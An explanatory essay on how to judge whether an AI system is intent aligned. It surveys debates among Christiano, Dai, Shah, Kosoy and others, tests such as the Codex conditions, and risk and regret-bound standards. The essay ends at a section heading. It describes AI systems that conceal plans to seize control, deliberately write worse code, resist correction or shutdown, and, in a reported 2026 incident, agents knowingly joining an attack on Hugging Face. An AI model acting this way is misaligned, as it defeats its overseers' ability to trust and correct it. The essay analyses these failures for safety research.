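# How to judge whether an AI system is intent aligned

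## What it means to call an AI intent aligned

An AI system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. The operator is the person or group whose wishes the system is supposed to serve, such as a customer talking to a chatbot or a company that has an AI agent maintain its software. The term comes from AI safety, the field of research on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. "Intent aligned" describes the system's motive, not whether it succeeds.

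The definition comes from a short post by Paul Christiano (2018), *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, which calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The alignment problem is then how to build powerful AI systems that fit this description. Christiano meant the definition to be narrow. It concerns getting a system to try to do the right thing. An aligned system still has to work out what the right thing is, and it may get that wrong, as a person may.

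### The assistant and the apples

Christiano's main illustration is a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what a person, H, wants. That assistant is aligned with H, and an AI that tries just as hard to do what its operator wants is aligned with its operator. The assistant can still misread an instruction, miss a bad side effect because they know too little about the world, or foresee the side effect without knowing that H would mind it. They might even try to build an aligned AI and end up building an unaligned one. None of these mistakes makes them less aligned. Teaching them everything about H would make them a better assistant, since they would guess H's wishes correctly more often, but it wouldn't make them more aligned.

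In his other example, an AI buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the sentence "The AI is trying to do what H wants." On the *de re* reading (Latin for "about the thing"), "what H wants" refers to the particular thing H wants, which is oranges. The sentence is then false, because the AI is not trying to get oranges. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the sentence means that the AI is aiming at "whatever H wants" under that description, which is true even though the AI is mistaken about what H wants. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so the AI in this example counts as aligned.

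The difference matters in practice once H mentions the oranges. An AI that aims to get whatever H wants goes back to the store, while one that aimed to get apples all along has no reason to, except perhaps to keep H happy. Until then, the two systems behave identically.

The *de dicto* aim also includes finding out what H wants. An aligned AI decides whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is of H's preference and how annoying the question would be. If it misjudges this and stays quiet when H would have welcomed the question, it has made a mistake but is still aligned on Christiano's definition.

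### What the definition leaves out

Calling an AI intent aligned therefore guarantees very little about results. The system may lack knowledge or skill, and Christiano allows that it can make moral and psychological errors. The outcome may also be bad because H wants something bad. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* points out that AI systems might end up aligned with companies that care about profit, or with a small group planning a coup, in which case a perfectly aligned AI would be trying to help with the coup.

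An intent-aligned AI can still cause a disaster. One that runs a power grid can black out a city by misjudging the load, even while doing its best to keep the power on.

The reverse case is more troubling for anyone who has to judge a system. An AI with quite different aims can behave well for years. The field's stock example is a system whose only goal is that there be more paperclips. If a firm pays it wages that it can spend on paperclips, it may do excellent work for as long as the arrangement suits it. The definition does not settle whether the system is "trying to do what H wants" in the meantime, which is one of several borderline cases. The system may also behave well because it expects people to retrain it if it doesn't. In either case the operator sees a long record of good work, which an aligned system would also have produced.

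Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. He thought it was a mistake to say that a system is trying to achieve whatever objective its training optimized, because evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, and people do not go through life trying to maximize it. He found "what H wants" even more problematic. And if a system is so weak that it cannot recognize H or communicate with H, it may be meaningless to ask whether it is aligned with H.

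### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, read Christiano's post as a proposal to divide the work into motivation and competence, which means building an AI that is trying to do what people want and making it capable enough to succeed. Researchers had often divided the problem into definition and optimization instead. They would first specify the behavior they wanted, typically as a utility function (a rule that assigns a score to every outcome), and then build a machine that scores highly.

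Shah preferred this split partly because humans already provide examples of good motivation. One person can sincerely try to help another, whereas nobody knows how to write down the ideal behavior for someone else's goals. He also expected errors to do less harm. If a utility function is even slightly wrong, a powerful optimizer may push toward exactly those outcomes where the function differs from what people really want. A well-meaning system that lacks competence is more likely to do minor damage, although Shah granted that it could still cause extinction, for instance by building an unaligned successor. He concluded that the major, urgent difficulty lies in the motivation half. He admitted that the split is informal, without the mathematics that comes with utility functions, and that few people had worked within it.

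Wei Dai, a frequent critic in these debates, thought it was useful to separate motivation from competence but did not accept that the urgent problems all concern motivation. He named two that concern competence: helping people better understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems. He also worried that well-motivated AIs could accidentally cause harm. They might give people power faster than their moral development could keep up with, invent entertainments that people cannot resist, or produce, at a user's own request, moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

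Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would probably realize that it should help people work out their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they had. I think Dai's answer is the strongest part of the exchange because it depends on what "irreversible" means.

We can measure an action's impact only against some set of values, and by assumption the AI does not yet know which values those are. With enough uncertainty, almost any action could count as irreversible. Dai gave the example of someone who cares only about preventing suffering. That person might wish they had spent every resource on stopping the technology that leads to space colonization, and they could not recover what they had spent on anything else.

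Christiano conceded part of Dai's objection. He said he should not have described the problems outside his definition as much less urgent, because a definition is a bad way to settle research priorities. He still wanted a separate name for the motive problem. Dai's objection does not refute the definition, but it limits what someone can conclude from judging a particular system to be intent aligned, because a system with the right motives can still be bad to deploy.

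### How the term came about

"Alignment" had a broader meaning at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did much of the early work in the field. MIRI's technical agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, used "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, applied the word to the whole research topic of developing advanced AI so that running it has good results, including debates about how fast an AI might gain capability. Christiano had been calling his own problem "AI control", after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but changed to "alignment" in 2017 after Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested it, which left the word with two meanings. Dai argued that the broad one had come first; Christiano objected that it would cover almost any research that makes AI more useful, even work on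 better predictions. Adding "intent" removed the ambiguity, and Christiano used the longer term in a 2019 talk, *AI alignment landscape*. Some confusion remains because *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* glosses intent alignment as the AI behaving as intended, which is a claim about conduct, so it helps to check which sense a developer means.

### How training shapes a model

Developers do not write motives into today's AI models. A large language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that together turn input text into output text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a product of this stage. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* gives the example of a list that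 pairs "strawberry" with "fraise" and "orange" with "orange", then breaks off after "apple". GPT-3 would probably continue with "pomme". It could translate, but only for a user who knew to set up the text this way, because it continued documents rather than following instructions.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on feedback, a form of trial and error. The model produces answers or carries out tasks, and the results get a score from human raters, another model that imitates their ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. The algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. The essay compares this to training a dog with treats.

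Feedback of this kind acts on behavior, and the same behavior can come from different motives. Suppose one model answers honestly because its operator wants honest answers, and another gives whatever answer will score well. Wherever the scorer rewards honesty, both models get the same reward, so training can't favor one over the other. Even if alignment has succeeded, it is therefore hard to know that it has. The essay calls this the assurance problem and suggests that it may be much harder than alignment itself.

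Since training can go wrong without anyone noticing, it matters whether people can fix the result. A system is corrigible if it leaves people able to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* explains why corrigibility may be hard to achieve. Whatever an agent's goal is, the agent will probably achieve it better by continuing to pursue it, so the agent has an incentive to protect the goal from change. The AI that simply wants apples has this incentive. An AI that aims at whatever H wants has much less of it, because allowing a change that H asks for is part of what H wants. Corrigibility is still different from intent alignment, because an aligned AI could resist a shutdown if it mistakenly believed that H would thank it later.

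### Why anyone needs a verdict

An operator who could check all of an AI system's work would have little need to ask about its motives, because they could throw out anything bad. But people lack the time or expertise to fully check some of the work they delegate to AI systems. Some research tries to make more of this work checkable. Amplification, for example, gives a human overseer AI assistants to help check it.

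In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano imagined a world in which people have delegated virtually all of the important cognitive work to machines. He compared misaligned systems to bad employees, ten for every human. He saw two obstacles to taking the work back. There may be nobody else to give it to, if no other way of getting things done is nearly as efficient. And people may not know whether things are going well until the systems already control the means of replacing them. He thought the most likely failure was gradual. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever comes of them, and cannot work out whom to hold responsible.

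If that is right, we have to judge whether a system is intent aligned before the delegation becomes hard to undo, and on better grounds than the developer's word. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* argues that when companies call a model aligned, they mean that it seems aligned to them. MIRI's agenda set a much higher bar, requiring both a system that seems to meet the challenge and a solid theoretical understanding of why confidence in it is justified.

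A decision-maker could apply any of three standards that fall between those two positions. They could accept a system once there is good evidence that its probability of causing a catastrophe will stay below a stated limit for as long as it is in use. They could rely on verified behavior, which means testing whether the system acts as an aligned one would, including in situations where it could misbehave without being detected. Or they could require a convincing argument that the training process produces a model with the intended motives.

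## Telling a wrong motive from an honest mistake

To apply any of these standards, an evaluator must first decide which failures count as evidence that an AI is not intent aligned. Hiding a plan to seize control counts, but buying the wrong fruit may not, because the AI may still be trying to do what its operator wants. Many failures are harder to classify, and even researchers who accept Christiano's definition disagree about them.

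### The harm that the AI overlooks

In a 2018 exchange with Dai, Christiano raised the difficult case of an AI that predicts people's behavior by simulating them in such detail that the simulated people are conscious and can suffer. AI safety researchers call this "mindcrime". Suppose the AI's user would be appalled by this, but the AI understands the user too poorly to realize that, or even that it should ask. Dai asked whether that AI is aligned.

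Christiano thought an AI that makes a moral error while trying to do what its user wants is still intent aligned. He contrasted it with an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone. That AI is misaligned because it knows its user doesn't want this, which is why it keeps the plan secret. Christiano accepted that an intent-aligned AI could in principle kill everyone, even secretly, through a mistake made while trying to do what its user wanted. He thought any sensible definition would have this consequence.

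Dai first read the definition as excluding an AI that commits mindcrime, because such an AI seemed to him to be trying to do something its user doesn't want. After Christiano explained that he intended the *de dicto* reading, Dai asked how broadly it applied. He imagined an AI with a hand-written procedure for inferring what the user wants, which generally works well but misses the user's objection to mindcrime. Christiano would apparently call this AI aligned too. But errors in learning someone's values vary in kind and degree. Dai thought some must be bad enough that Christiano would no longer describe the AI as trying to do what the user wants, but he couldn't tell which ones.

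Dai suggested replacing the yes-or-no question with a percentage. An AI is "X% aligned" if, given unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the most value physically possible in the universe. Assuming unlimited computing power rules out a lack of time to think as the cause of a bad result.

Christiano had two objections to the measure. First, the value an AI achieves depends on many things besides its motives. For example, competition might push it into a risky physics experiment that accidentally destroys the world. Without competition it could avoid such risks, but then the result would mostly depend on how well people think through what they want. Second, he thought the measure set an unrealistic problem. With unlimited computing power, someone could probably score well by running accurate software copies of human brains very fast, which is quite different from the approaches to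 alignment he considered promising.

Dai didn't see why that counted against the measure, because such copies would also be trying to do what the user wants. He said people could define further terms, such as "competitively aligned" or "feasibly aligned", if practical limits mattered.

Christiano then proposed the name "asymptotically aligned" for the idealized property, which a system has if, given unlimited computing power and perfect information about the operator, it would make the best decisions according to the operator's preferences. He wanted to keep "aligned" for systems as they run in the real world. An AI with a poor model of its user would have a perfect one in the idealized case, so the idealized definition would leave out the problem they were discussing, even though it matters a lot in practice. "Preferences" was a placeholder for something nobody had defined, which would include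 what the operator would want after careful reflection.

Christiano had already said that an AI with a poor model of its user could still be aligned, so Dai was puzzled that he objected to a definition that ignores that difficulty. Christiano answered by restating his verdicts on mindcrime and the secret plot, which are clear but don't show how to classify a new case.

Asymptotic alignment separates Christiano's two examples the way he wanted. With perfect information about the user, the AI that overlooked the suffering would stop, while the AI that was plotting would continue more effectively. Nobody can give an AI perfect information about its user, so this can't serve as a practical test. But the idea behind it is useful: an honest mistake is one the system would correct if it knew more.

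Christiano and Dai also disagreed about how much the vagueness mattered. Christiano pointed out that nobody will build an AI that knows every relevant fact and never makes a morally important mistake. Anyone who talks about aligned AI must therefore mean a milder standard, and no one had stated a convincing one. He expected a standard to be easier to state after more progress on the alignment problem. Dai thought the confusion could lead to serious policy errors, because a reader might take "this method can achieve alignment" to mean far more than the writer intended. Someone who has to approve or reject a system today has more reason to share Dai's worry, since they can't wait for the concept to become clearer.

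Dai also worried about the honest mistakes themselves, arguing that an AI that understands people less well than a typical human does will have to either refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant would. Christiano replied that understanding the user is only one of many things that affect how safe an assistant is, and that other factors could favor the AI. Neither had measurements to settle the point.

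### Kosoy's objection

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher who works on mathematical theories of learning, thought the distinction had a more basic problem than being unclear in some cases. Her main example was inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program observes a person's behavior, infers the goals that would explain it, and then pursues those goals for them. The program needs a model of how people act on their goals, including how often they fail to. If it assumes that people always choose what they want most, for instance, it will infer that someone struggling to quit smoking wants cigarettes.

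Suppose the program's model of people is so inadequate that the program infers entirely the wrong goals. We could say it is still intent aligned, because it is trying to do what the user wants and is merely wrong about what that is. We could also say it is pursuing something completely unrelated to the user's wishes. Kosoy asked where one ends and the other begins. Since both descriptions fit the same program, whether it is intent aligned seems to depend partly on how we interpret the algorithm, even though the harm to the user is the same either way.

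She also gave a more abstract version of the problem. An agent that learns has to start with some beliefs, which statisticians call a prior. Suppose one quantity in those beliefs is labeled "true reward", which by definition means whatever the user truly wants, and the agent always takes the action it expects to produce the most of it. One can call this agent intent aligned and blame anything terrible it does on an innocent mistake. But Kosoy observed that unless the agent's prior contains the right assumptions about true reward, it "can be anything at all". For example, it might start out convinced that people scream when they are pleased.

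Kosoy also doubted that well-meant mistakes would stay small. She described an AI that comes to believe it is in a simulation controlled by a hostile, more powerful AI. In that simulation, the user would approve some irreversible action, so the AI takes it and causes a catastrophe in the real world. The AI makes this mistake while carrying out a sophisticated plan that it believes its user would agree to.

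Shah replied that an AI isn't corrigible if it takes an irreversible action when it can predict that its user would say no, and that it would be hard to argue that such an AI is intent aligned. Kosoy answered that the AI may be unable to predict this, because the user says yes in the world it believes in. The real user might also say yes if something had manipulated them. Shah agreed that flawed reasoning could lead to disaster in this way, but saw no argument that this was more likely than an AI pursuing goals that differ from what people want.

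Shah answered that the inverse reinforcement learning program, as Kosoy described it, is not intent aligned, though he could see the fuzziness. He thought it was even clearer that the program is not corrigible. He accepted that the verdict depends on an interpretation of the algorithm, but said that the interpretation doesn't have to be a human's and can still provide a lot of evidence about whether a system is safe. He thought the verdict would be fairly clear in most cases to someone with all the information about the situation. He also agreed that no single action can settle the verdict, and suggested that it could depend on what the agent would have done in other situations.

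Corrigibility may well be the clearer idea, but checking for it can't replace asking about motive. Christiano's intuition was that corrigible systems are aligned, but that aligned systems need not be corrigible. An AI that effectively pursued a person's long-term values might take power from them in the short term to keep them safer or to expand faster. So a judge who finds that a system resists correction has learned something important about its safety, but not yet that its motives are wrong.

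Shah's verdict on the program is also harder to defend than he made it sound, because on the *de dicto* reading the program does seem to be trying to do what the user wants. The way the program would respond to correction could justify his verdict. When H mentions the oranges, an AI that aims at whatever H wants goes back to the store. When a user tells Kosoy's program that it has misunderstood, the program may interpret the complaint through the same faulty model of people and treat it as more behavior to explain by the goals it has already inferred. If nothing the user can say or do would change the program's goal, then "what the user wants" is only a label for that goal.

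This suggests a practical criterion, which is that an error is honest to the extent that the system would drop it after receiving evidence the operator could realistically provide. Whether the system would do so is a fact about the system, so the criterion leaves less to interpretation than Kosoy feared. Her worry about catastrophe remains, because the evidence may arrive too late. That is one reason she would rather have a mathematical limit on the user's expected loss than a verdict on the system's intentions.

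In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk by the AI researcher Anca Dragan, she said that even a tiny error in a system's model of the human can have a catastrophic effect on the goal it infers, if the error is in just the wrong place. She also described a condition under which improving the model guarantees that the inferred goal improves too. The person's behavior has to be "log-concave" in the numbers that describe their goal. Roughly, this means that as those numbers vary, the probability of what the person did rises to a single peak and then falls, so two very different goals can't each be the best explanation among similar goals. Dragan thought that people probably don't satisfy the condition exactly, but almost do. When it holds, a better understanding of people leads to better service, as one would expect if the system had made an honest mistake, but when it fails, a system with a nearly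 perfect model of its user could be working toward something the user doesn't want at all.

The same difficulty affects the judge, who is trying to infer an AI's goals from its behavior. Any agent's behavior results from a goal combined with some way of turning goals into actions. The same behavior could come from an agent that pursues a goal competently, one that has the opposite goal and always picks the worst option for achieving it, or one that has no goal and acts out of habit. A mathematical proof shows that watching an agent cannot single out the correct explanation, no matter how many environments it is watched in. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one. An observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Kosoy was therefore right that judging motives takes interpretation,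 at least when the judge can only observe behavior.

### A careful assistant with a dangerous tool

It can also be unclear which system we are judging. In a later exchange, Dai described a program that imitates a well-meaning human and can consult an "oracle", a superintelligent system that answers questions. Because the imitation isn't careful enough, it asks a question that causes the oracle to start pursuing harmful ends, and the world is destroyed.

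Shah first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation presumably didn't want to destroy the world and didn't foresee what its question would do. Dai replied that once the oracle starts pursuing harmful ends, the whole system is no longer trying to do what H wants. Christiano thought that the oracle is not aligned when it receives such questions, and that the human and oracle together are not aligned in situations where the human would ask them. Shah later said he roughly agreed.

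Dai noticed that this makes alignment a property of a system in a situation. He asked when anyone could call the AI itself aligned, and suggested it might be when people can reasonably expect to keep it out of the situations where its alignment fails. A judge should therefore state the scope of a verdict. If a company sells a language model together with search tools, memory and other AI agents, a finding about the language model alone doesn't cover the product.

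### Three attempts at a usable test

Chen, Tworek, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed conditions that a researcher can check by experiment. The paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. Suppose that a model produces output B when the user would prefer output A. The model is intent misaligned if it meets two conditions:

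- It is capable of producing A instead.
- It is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model can have an ability that it doesn't normally use. Researchers can show that the ability is present by rewording the request, giving the model some extra training (far less than it originally received), or altering its internal workings. They can also show that the model succeeds at another task that requires the ability.

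"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" tested Codex for this kind of failure by placing examples of code before a programming problem. Codex wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after correct ones, even when the request included an instruction to write correct code, and the gap was wider for larger models. The comparison shows that Codex could have written the better code. It is weaker evidence that Codex could tell which kind of code the user wanted, although the explicit instruction makes that plausible.

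These conditions replace a question about motive with questions about ability, which are much easier to answer. But they are only meant to be sufficient for misalignment. A system that doesn't meet them may be misaligned in some other way, so the test can't show that a system is aligned. It can also count honest mistakes as misalignment. A tired translator may mistranslate a word they know well. They could have translated it correctly and knew the client wanted that, yet nobody would accuse them of working against the client. An occasional slip by an AI could meet both conditions in the same way. The case for misalignment is stronger when the failure is systematic, as it was when the bugs in the examples predictably made the code worse.

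Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, instead defined intent alignment in terms of an agent's behavioral objective, which is what the agent appears to be optimizing for. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's behavior. An early version of his definition called an agent intent aligned if this objective "is aligned with humans". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, asked what it means for an objective to be aligned.

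Carlsmith describes a robot whose objective is to beat him at chess. A weak robot harmlessly concentrates on making good moves. A stronger robot with the same objective might work out how to drug his tea. One could call the weak robot's objective aligned because the robot does nothing bad with the abilities and opportunities it actually has. Or one could require that the objective remain safe however powerfully a robot pursues it.

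Hubinger's first revised definition of intent alignment was circular, as Carlsmith noticed, because it relied on a second term that was itself defined using intent alignment. Hubinger then settled on the stricter requirement, under which an agent is intent aligned if the optimal policy for its behavioral objective is aligned with humans. The optimal policy is the best possible way of pursuing that objective, and it is aligned with humans if it doesn't take actions that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic. The chess robot fails this test even while it is only moving pieces.

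Under this definition, as under Dai's measure, the judge sets incompetence aside and considers how the system would act if it pursued its goal perfectly. This helps predict what might happen when a developer replaces the system with a more capable one that has the same goal. The definition is difficult to apply to a real system because the judge first has to infer the goal, and behavior doesn't determine the goal without assumptions about the system's mistakes.

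In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) called behavior misaligned if it is unintended and arises because of problems with the system's objectives. A fully aligned system would not behave that way in response to any physically possible input, while a practically aligned system doesn't do so in response to the inputs it actually receives. Carlsmith used this distinction mainly to discuss AI systems that seek power, but it applies equally to other misaligned behavior. It also clarifies Dai's question about situations, since keeping a system away from the inputs that would make it misbehave can make it practically aligned without making it fully aligned.

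His definition helps in deciding how much a clean record proves. It doesn't help tell a wrong motive from an honest mistake, because it assumes someone has already traced the behavior to a problem with the objectives.

The table applies all three approaches to four cases. In the first, the AI has had no sign that H prefers oranges. In the second, the AI runs simulations that suffer, without considering whether H would object. In the third, the AI deliberately writes worse code than it could, knowing that H wants working code. In the fourth, the AI does good work while waiting for a chance to take control.

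| Case | Codex conditions | Hubinger's definition | Carlsmith's distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fruit | No finding of misalignment, because the AI couldn't tell that H wanted oranges | Aligned if its objective is to get whatever H wants, since perfect pursuit of that would bring oranges | No misaligned behavior, because the fault lies in a belief and not in the objective |
| Overlooked moral harm | Misaligned if the AI had an acceptable alternative and is able to recognize that H would object; otherwise no finding | Aligned if its objective is whatever H wants; misaligned if its objective leaves the simulated people out | No misaligned behavior if the AI was only ignorant; neither practically nor fully aligned if its objective is at fault |
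| Deliberately worse code | Misaligned, because both conditions hold | Misaligned if perfect pursuit of its objective would still mean giving H bad code | Neither practically nor fully aligned, because the misbehavior has already happened |
| Concealed plan | No finding until the AI produces something H wouldn't want, such as a false report about its plans | Misaligned, because perfect pursuit of its objective includes taking control | Practically aligned if the chance never comes and it does nothing else wrong; not fully aligned |

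The worse code is the easiest case to judge, because the judge can examine a bad output and run experiments to find out what the model was able to do. The concealed plan is the most serious case, but the Codex conditions don't apply to it while the AI's visible work is good. The judge can reach the right answer with Hubinger's definition only if they already know the AI's objective, which the AI is concealing.

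The tests disagree about the overlooked harm, and this matters for today's language models, which were trained on a great deal of moral argument. Such a model may well answer correctly when asked whether its user would object to a certain side effect, even though it caused that side effect an hour earlier without considering the question. Under the Codex conditions, this model is misaligned if it had an acceptable alternative. Christiano's definition allows a more lenient verdict, that the model was trying to help and failed to think of something it could have worked out. To decide between these verdicts, a judge can point out the harm and see what the model does next. A model that was merely thoughtless should stop, and should also avoid similar harms in tasks where nobody reminds it. If it stops only when someone mentions the harm, thoughtlessness becomes a less likely explanation.

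### Can hindsight make any failure look misaligned?

All these tests require knowing what the operator wanted. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that this makes alignment poorly defined. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the person would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies the relevant intention independently of the outcome, people can call almost any harmful result "unintended" afterward. Misalignment could then explain every failure, and no evidence could count against that explanation.

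Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system might reasonably have seemed aligned, given what people knew and intended at the time. If transformers later caused severe harm to society, someone who judged by consequences could decide that the system had been misaligned all along. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an action by what a person could have known when they acted. People should likewise set the target for an AI system before they see the results.

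He is right about judgments that rest on outcomes alone. Suppose H comes home, sees the apples and says, "I wanted oranges." H may have wanted oranges all day or may have decided on seeing the apples, and without an earlier record neither H nor the judge may be able to tell. If H did want oranges all along, the AI brought the wrong fruit, but to show that it was misaligned under the Codex conditions, a judge would also need to show that it could have told what H wanted. Hubinger and Carlsmith both require a fault in the AI's objective. Under any of these tests, a judge can't conclude that the AI had the wrong motive just because H didn't want the result.

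Judging a concealed plan to be misaligned doesn't depend on hindsight either. If an AI hides what it is doing from H, that is evidence that it expected H to object, and the evidence exists before any harm occurs. So the argument shows that people can misuse the concept of misalignment, but not that the concept has no definite content. Christiano could accept Großmann's conclusion about outcomes, since both hold that an aligned system can cause harm by accident.

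People judging in hindsight can also excuse a system too easily. After almost any failure, a developer can find some description under which the AI was trying to help, perhaps by finishing the task or by following the literal wording of a request. Defenders of Kosoy's "true reward" agent could even call everything it does a mistake. Writing down in advance what the operator wants guards against both unfair blame and unfair excuses.

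Großmann's second argument is that human values don't provide a single, stable target. People disagree about what AI should aim at, it is hard to find out what they really want, and their wishes change. Intent alignment avoids some of this because it concerns a particular operator, so nobody has to settle what humanity values. Disagreement is still a problem if the operator is a company whose managers want different things. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, but Großmann objects that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That objection is serious for society as a whole, but a written rule about whose decision is final is often enough for a company.

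Seth Herd, who has written about how people use the term "intent alignment", uses it more narrowly to mean roughly that a system follows a person's instructions as that person intended them, in the short term. Under this definition, the judge doesn't have to work out anyone's deepest values, but instructions can still be ambiguous. An instruction to optimize a computer processor, for example, doesn't specify how far the AI should go or what it may sacrifice. The judge also needs to know who the AI's operator is before the test begins, because that determines whether the AI should obey a disgruntled programmer who takes over the channel through which it receives instructions.

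Changing wishes are harder to handle because the AI may be what changes them. Großmann calls it "performative target shift" when a system's actions influence the preferences people later use to evaluate it. If an AI talked H into liking apples, H would then rate it highly. The judge could detect this from a record of H's earlier preference, but can't just hold the AI to that record, because people also change their minds for good reasons. A reasonable compromise is to accept changes that H makes with accurate information, and to examine separately any change that the AI encouraged and benefited from.

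Even when the target is settled, a judge needs more than the outcome to tell what a system was trying to do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, called the 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face a "misalignment incident". Großmann reports that the agents recognized the attack as unintended but continued, and that one of them reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. If a system knows that its operator doesn't want something and could refrain from doing it, the Codex conditions count the act as misaligned, whatever the system hoped to gain. Its reasons still matter for predicting its behavior. An agent that joined the attack because its peers did might behave well alone, whereas one that wanted to finish the task by any means might not, so the judge has to find out what the agent does without its peers.

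## Judging by the risk of catastrophe over time

People who disagree about what an AI system was trying to do may still agree on what they most want it to avoid. Under one standard based on that agreement, a system is acceptable if the probability that it deliberately causes a catastrophe over a stated period is below a stated limit. A catastrophe here is harm that nobody can reverse, such as an AI seizing the computers its operator would need to shut it down.

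### How small risks add up

The hazard rate is the probability of a catastrophe in the next unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If it stays at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99% over one year and 0.99^100, or about 37%, over a century. The chance of a catastrophe within the century is therefore about 63%.

If the hazard starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and they total less than 2% however long the system runs. But the total can grow without limit even if the hazard falls every year, as it slowly does when the hazard is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on.

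| Yearly hazard | Chance of catastrophe in 10 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| 1% at first, halving every year | just under 2% | just under 2% |

A hazard might fall because the operator keeps finding and fixing faults, or rise because a more capable system with more authority has better opportunities to do harm. Anyone who accepts a system because of the bottom row needs a reason to expect the halving. A first year without incident is a poor reason, since an AI waiting for a good opportunity to do harm would also cause no incidents that year.

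The limit looks even stricter when we divide it among individual decisions. Suppose a system makes 100 million decisions a year, or a billion over ten years, and the operator will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in that time. If every decision carries the same small, independent risk, each can have at most about a one in 100 billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That rate is far too low to establish with ordinary tests.

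The assumption of independence also matters, because two systems can have the same 1% total risk for different reasons. One might go wrong only on some extremely rare input, so that each of its billion decisions adds a little to the risk. Another might have a 99% chance of being harmless and a 1% chance of wanting control and taking it at the first good opportunity. Making half as many decisions would halve the risk from rare inputs, but it might do nothing about a hidden motive. Running several copies and letting them vote wouldn't help with the motive either, because every copy would have it.

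### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano distinguishes two settings in which a developer might use an AI. In a low-stakes setting, a small number of decisions cannot do serious harm. One example is a company using a model to draft product descriptions. If the drafts get worse because the products have changed, someone notices, the developer trains the model on the new cases, and little harm is done. Christiano thinks continued training can handle most such failures, because the developer trains on the same unusual inputs the system receives in use.

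In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can do irreversible harm. Christiano worries that a model might fail by deciding that now is the time to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct its failures. The developer would then be unable to fix the problem with another round of training.

Christiano doesn't think a model has to be perfect to be safe in this setting. It only has to avoid failures from which people could never recover, including any that happen in the laboratory, and it can leave a very wide margin around them. For example, a model that manages a company's servers could refuse any action that might disable the backups, even though many of those actions would have been fine. He hopes that doing the job while keeping this margin is not much harder than doing the job alone, and that developers can train for the margin, which means detecting models that would abandon it in situations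 they have not yet met.

One critic doubted that anyone could separate avoiding catastrophe from the rest of an ambitious task. If an AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, its developers can divide the work into many small decisions and use voting so that a few random errors do no harm. But an AI that understands the situation poorly would make many errors in the same direction. The value of one decision can also depend on the others. For example, a single wrong character may crash an otherwise correct program but makes no difference in one that is already broken.

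Christiano replied that whoever scores the AI's decisions could take such interactions into account, and that he was trying to rule out one class of failures and didn't expect the result to be the best possible policy. That is a fair defense of his research goal, but the criticism still affects how a judge should classify a setting. If a bank lets an AI approve small loans and nobody reviews them for a year, the stakes are those of the whole year's lending, even if the bank regards each loan as low-stakes.

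### What a regret bound guarantees

In learning theory, a regret bound is a standard limit on how badly a system can do while it is still learning. The regret of a decision is the difference between the results of the learner's choice and the best policy, and the bound limits the total regret over a series of decisions. *Generalizing the Regret*, a 2025 journal article, describes the expected total regret as the usual measure of algorithms that make decisions in sequence.

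Suppose we scale losses so that the largest possible loss on one decision is 1, and a proof shows that total regret over T decisions is at most 2√T. For a million decisions the limit is 2,000, so the average regret is at most 0.2% of the largest possible loss. For 100 million decisions the average is at most 0.02%. In a low-stakes setting this is an excellent guarantee, and it improves the longer the system runs.

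In a high-stakes setting, the largest possible loss is a catastrophe, and the same bound allows 2,000 of them in the first million decisions. By 100 million decisions it allows 20,000, even though the average loss per decision has fallen. To keep the chance of catastrophe below 1%, we would need a proof that the expected total loss over the whole period is less than one hundredth of the loss from a single catastrophe.

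Such a proof isn't possible for a learner that starts out ignorant. Suppose it faces two doors and doesn't know which one leads to a fatal drop. Whichever door it tends to choose, that door could be the fatal one. Learning theorists call an irreversible mistake like this a trap. *Generalizing the Regret* studies a version of regret that applies a function to each loss before adding them up, which would let an analyst give severe mistakes more weight. That changes the score but doesn't help the learner find out which door is safe.

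The learner needs either some knowledge at the start or someone it can ask. Kosoy and Michael Cohen, who also works on mathematical guarantees for AI, have each tried to build one on that basis.

### Kosoy's comparison with not running the AI

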